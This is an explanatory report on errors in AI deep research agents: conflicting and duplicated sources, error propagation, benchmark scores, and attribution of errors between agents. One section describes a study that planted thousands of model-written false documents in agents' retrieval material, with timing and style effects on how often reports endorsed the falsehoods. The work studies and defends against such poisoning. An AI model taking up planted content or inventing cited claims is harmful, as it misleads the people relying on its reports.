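Blocking a list of known sites can replace some of this detection, but it may not remove their claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it, but Claude agreed with the contested claims about as often in both conditions (10 and 13 of the 34 answers). The sample is small, but one possible reason is that sites missing from the list had published the same claims.

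## What do these errors do to long answers?

In a long report, later sentences often build on earlier ones, so one mistake can end up in several places, even if no one has planted a page. Suppose a deep research agent is writing a report on factory safety from the six original Hartwell passages. The table shows the effect of one lost phrase at each step.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extraction | P1, P2 and P3 each lose "at least" and become "The fire killed 30 people." |
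| Merging | P6's claim that the fire injured 30 people joins them, because the wording is nearly the same. |
| Counting sources | Four passages now support 30 deaths, and two support 47. |
| Choosing | The system detects a contradiction and picks 30 by majority. |
| Writing | "The fire killed 30 people", with four citations. |

The sentence's only evidence about deaths is one news agency's early minimum, though its four citations make it look well supported. The agent may then reason from the wrong figure. If 200 people were at work that day, it could calculate that 15% of them died, when the correct share is 23.5%. It could also describe Hartwell as less deadly than a fire that killed 40 people.

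Losing the qualifier is the most harmful error, because the two figures would be tied even with a correct merge and a correct source count. A final check against the sources might miss it, because P1 contains the words "30 killed".

### The chance of a report without errors

An example with assumed numbers shows how such errors add up. A report makes 40 claims, and the sources disagree about 8 of them. The system detects 70% of these conflicts and correctly resolves 80% of those it detects. When it misses a conflict, it states the right claim half the time by chance. The other 32 claims are all correct.

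The probability that a contested claim comes out right is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

Each contested claim therefore has a 29% chance of being wrong, and the report contains 8 × 0.29, or about 2.3, wrong claims on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is 0.71⁸, or about 6%. Even perfecting one of the two steps would leave most reports with at least one error:

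| System | Wrong claims on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.3 | 6% |
| Notices every conflict | 1.6 | 17% |
| Settles every conflict it notices correctly | 1.2 | 27% |

Better arbitration helps more than better detection here because the model still states the correct claim in half of the conflicts it misses. If that share were below a third, perhaps because the wrong claims had more copies, perfect detection would help more.

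Errors in a real report are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, all eight contested claims depend on the same choice between two sources. The report then has a 71% chance of containing no errors and a 29% chance of containing eight, so the average is still 2.3 errors.

A conclusion that depends on several contested claims is less reliable than any one of them. If errors are independent, three contested claims are all correct only 36% of the time.

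### Faithful to its sources and still false

A report is faithful if its sources support its claims, and true if those claims are correct. If the search had returned only a page that wrongly gave exactly 30 deaths, a report that repeated the figure would be faithful but false. The same can happen when a page is out of date, or when the report cites one side of a dispute and omits the other.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) measured both kinds of error using 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's "Good Article" review. Deep research agents wrote an article on each subject, with instructions not to use Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the facts and compared them with the Wikipedia article and with the pages the agents had cited.

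| System | Contradicted Wikipedia | Contradicted the cited page | Supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research, GPT-4.1 | 24.69% | 2.94% | 7.34% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research, GPT-5 | 10.45% | 3.14% | 67.60% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, o3 | 9.12% | 3.95% | 57.44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 7.62% | 4.23% | 66.98% |

The first column gives the share of an agent's statements that conflicted with facts in the Wikipedia article, and the second gives the share that conflicted with the pages cited for them. The GPT-4.1 system contradicted its cited pages least often, but it contradicted Wikipedia far more often than the other ten systems, whose rates ranged from 7.6% to 11.4%.

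Wang and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4.1 system may have repeated incorrect information from its sources. But the last column shows that this system rarely cited anything, and a statement without a citation can't contradict its cited page. Some of the errors may have come from the model itself. The result still shows that a low rate of contradiction with cited pages is weak evidence that a report is true.

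Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard. Even a reviewed article can be wrong, and a false statement about something the article omits would not count as a conflict.

### Which agent introduced the error?

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Some search and summarise pages, others write research notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to trace an error back through these steps.

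Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, looking for unsupported content and missing or incomplete citations. To trace an error in the final report, it tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator's sentence follows from its input and has the right citations, the method tests the agent that supplied the input, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

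Hirsch and colleagues tested three open systems on 20 of the 100 research tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a public benchmark. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B for its research notes. MS-Agent used GPT-5 as its orchestrator and GPT-5 mini or nano for the other roles. TrajectoryKit used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout. The first five rows give the share of sampled sentences or extracts that contained an error.

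| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Share of final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Agents were far more reliable when they worked from one page than when they combined several. This fits the earlier evidence on merging and conflict. However, the agents also used different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

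In AI-Q, the research notes had the highest error rate, yet the method traced 84.7% of final errors to the orchestrator. Many faulty notes probably never reached the report. The orchestrator also may not have been the only agent at fault in those cases, because the method checks for missing citations first. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method stops at the missing citation. About 31% of AI-Q's final-report errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation errors.

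One error from AI-Q shows how a made-up claim can gain citations. A search tool summarised pages about a new US Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would put tracking data into joint databases, a claim that appeared in none of the pages. A research agent repeated the claim and attached links to two real articles. The orchestrator then wrote a similar sentence with three citations. Both later agents were faithful to what they had received, so only tracing the claim back to the search tool revealed the error.

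The automated labels matched human judgements for 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate. The method checks support and citations but not truth, so a sentence that accurately reported and cited a false page would pass every test.

The researchers used their findings to make two simple changes to AI-Q and tested each on 50 tasks. One replaced the research notes with extracts from the original pages. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 64.5% to about 70%, with no clear effect on the overall quality score. The standard errors were about 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

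### False conclusions that arrive late

An error that enters just before the agent starts writing has little chance of correction, whereas an earlier one may disappear as the agent finds better evidence. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), using the tasks in DeepResearch Bench. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and checked it against authoritative sources. DeepSeek-V4 Pro then wrote documents supporting the false conclusion, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

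The researchers added these documents to the material that two open agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve. Each agent ran with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

No report endorsed the false conclusion without the added documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding more had little further effect, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. This differs from the experiments in which repetition changed many answers, perhaps because one document was often enough to produce the false conclusion. In those experiments, other sources often contradicted the copied claim, whereas some of these false conclusions were about studies or events that didn't exist, so few pages would have addressed them directly.

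Timing had a much larger effect:

| When the false documents entered | Reports that endorsed the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
| During the research | 44.2% |
| Just before the final writing | 85.5% |

WebThinker resisted false documents better than DeerFlow did when the documents arrived early in the research, but not when they arrived just before writing. Zhu and colleagues think WebThinker's further research sometimes displaced the false evidence. If so, WebThinker didn't reliably identify the evidence as false when it wrote the report.

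The models could recognise the documents as misleading when that was their only task. The study kept a document only if five models with search tools had all classified it as misleading, including the three that ran the agents. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that, in shorter tasks, models adopted solutions they had rejected in a separate check.

Documents also misled more reports when styled as papers (61.0%) than as social media posts (37.5%). When the researchers gave the documents to Gemini Deep Research, it endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. They had to supply the documents as local files, which the agent may treat differently from search results.

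### Contradictions left in the report

An agent can also find conflicting evidence and fail to reconcile it. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench on each of two systems, Open Deep Research with GPT-5 and Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash. They examined the full records of the agents' work, including searches and intermediate reasoning, and used GPT-5 to classify the errors.

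| Error | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Added content that the evidence didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Of the 33 reports in the neglected-contradictions category, 27 also contained unsupported content. These counts don't show how often the agents miss contradictions, because the study didn't establish how many tasks had conflicting evidence. The category also includes relying too heavily on one source, which can happen without a contradiction.

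One task was to assess whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region. For one airport, a search result gave direct spending of $295 million, while the report gave $153 million and didn't explain the difference. The report also quoted two rates for estimating employment, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat. For 500,000 seats, these give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs. The report gave 1,560, which matches neither.

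The study also covered agents that look for a specific answer, and their main problems came earlier. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-5 mini stopped too soon in 75 cases and the specialised research model MiroThinker-30B in one. Agents that stop early can miss contrary evidence, as happened in *DRNoise*.

### What the usual scores miss

Factual-precision scores, such as *FActScore*, measure the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. All three can miss problems caused by conflicting or copied sources.

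The 40-claim report in the worked example could have perfect factual precision if the checker used the same passages as the writer, because at least one passage supports each contested claim, even the wrong ones. *ConflictScore* gives a similar example with six claims. Every claim has at least one supporting document, so a score like FActScore would be 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the claims, and the answer doesn't mention this.

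*ConflictScore* measures such disagreement in two ways. The first is the share of claims with both supporting and contradicting documents, which is 4/6 or 0.67 in the example. The second calculates, for each claim,

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and averages the results, which gives 0.38. Lower values are better on both measures.

Copies also distort these scores. If an answer cites an agency story and three reprints, all four citations can count as correct, although they share one evidence root. The second ConflictScore measure has the same weakness. If one document contradicts a claim and three copies of another document support it, the ratio is 0.25, whereas counting evidence roots would give 0.5.

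Appropriate caution also does little to raise the scores. If the only source is the agency's first report, "30 people died" overstates what anyone knows, while "the agency reported at least 30 deaths on Monday" does not, but a lenient checker could mark both as supported. Leaving out the disputed claims that a reader most needs to know about can also keep a report's precision high.

### How *MiroEval* treats conflicting evidence

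*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the company MiroMind, adds a separate label for disagreement. It has 100 tasks, 30 of which include files such as images or spreadsheets. An evaluating agent splits each report into claims, searches the web and any attached files for evidence, and labels each claim right, wrong, unknown or "conflict", which means that different sources lead to different conclusions.

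The published results give conflict counts only for the 30 tasks with files. Across ten systems, the label applied to 2.4% to 4.6% of claims. At those rates, a 40-claim report would have one or two contested claims, compared with eight in the worked example. With the same assumed error rates, the chance of getting at least one contested claim wrong would be 29% for a report with one and about 50% for a report with two. The true number of contested claims could be higher, because the evaluating agent may miss conflicting evidence.

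*MiroEval* flags these conflicts without determining which source is right. Its factuality score is the average share of claims labelled correct, so a conflict lowers the score as much as an error does.

A second score, out of 100, rates whether a system identified and resolved conflicting evidence during its research. On the 70 text-only tasks, the 13 systems scored between 54.2 for Doubao and 86.4 for MiroThinker-H1, MiroMind's own system. This score can reveal a contradiction that a system saw but left out of its report, but only if the system makes its intermediate steps available. *MiroEval* also found that much of what the reports stated could not be traced to those steps. The best system scored 63.3 for traceability.

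### Does handling conflicts improve long answers?

ArbGraph, by Niu and colleagues, is a fairly direct test because it merges claims and settles contradictions before writing. It gives each claim a credibility *p* between 0 and 1 and starts with the pairs of contradictory claims that have the highest intensity:

intensity = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (1 + |*p*₁ − *p*₂|)

This favours pairs in which both claims are credible and neither is much more credible than the other. A language model reads the two claims together with the claims that support them, and picks a winner if the evidence is sufficient. The log-odds of the winner's credibility *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rise by 0.8, and the loser's fall by 0.8. The system repeats this for several rounds and then discards claims with a credibility below 0.3. Two claims that both start at 0.5 would move to 0.69 and 0.31 after one decision, so the loser would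 stay just above the threshold. A second loss would lower it to 0.17, and the system would discard it.

Niu and colleagues measured how many facts from a reference answer appeared in each long answer:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| Best alternative tested (a method that searches over lines of reasoning) | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| ArbGraph | 83.3% | 84.9% |

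ArbGraph scored about 20 points higher than ordinary RAG but only 3 to 4 points higher than the best alternative, so most of the improvement seems possible without explicit arbitration. The comparison tests the whole system at once, so we can't tell from it how much merging contributed. The models were small, and the score rewards correct facts without directly penalising false ones. Niu and colleagues also report fewer unsupported claims.

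Gains on shorter answers were smaller. Wang and colleagues found that their system, ConflictRAG, improved results by 5 to 6 percentage points on three sets of questions. Some of this gain arose because the model judging the answers gave higher scores to ConflictRAG's structured format, and a cautious correction for this reduced the gain to 3.1 to 3.7 points. In the same tests, Self-RAG, which filters evidence as it writes, did slightly worse than ordinary RAG on one set (47.8% against 49.2%). Wang and colleagues suspect that its filter removed too much contradictory evidence.

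Telling a model to be balanced had almost no measurable effect on longer reports. *ConflictScore* tested this with three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics. The table gives the average share of claims with conflicting evidence, so lower is better.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about conflict | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Hedge and consider all perspectives | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
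| Detailed rules on hedging and attribution | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

The way reports are scored may partly explain this result. If a report fairly gives one source's view and then another's, the extractor may split them into two claims, each with evidence against it. A balanced report would then score as badly as a one-sided one.

Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better, at least on multiple-choice questions. Four models answered questions with search results, then received a list of the conflicts in their answers and tried again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Among questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of right ones wrong. One answer that became wrong was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. Detecting the conflict didn't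 help the model judge which documents to believe, and it switched its answer after several stated that chewing gum there is illegal too.

Checking a long report after writing it had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues gave DeerFlow's finished reports to a second agent, which searched for evidence on each claim and revised the text. The share of reports endorsing the false conclusion fell from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Adding a prompt at the start to verify evidence lowered the share further for two of the models. But with Intern-S1-Pro, the share was 62% with both measures and 57% or 58% with either one alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.
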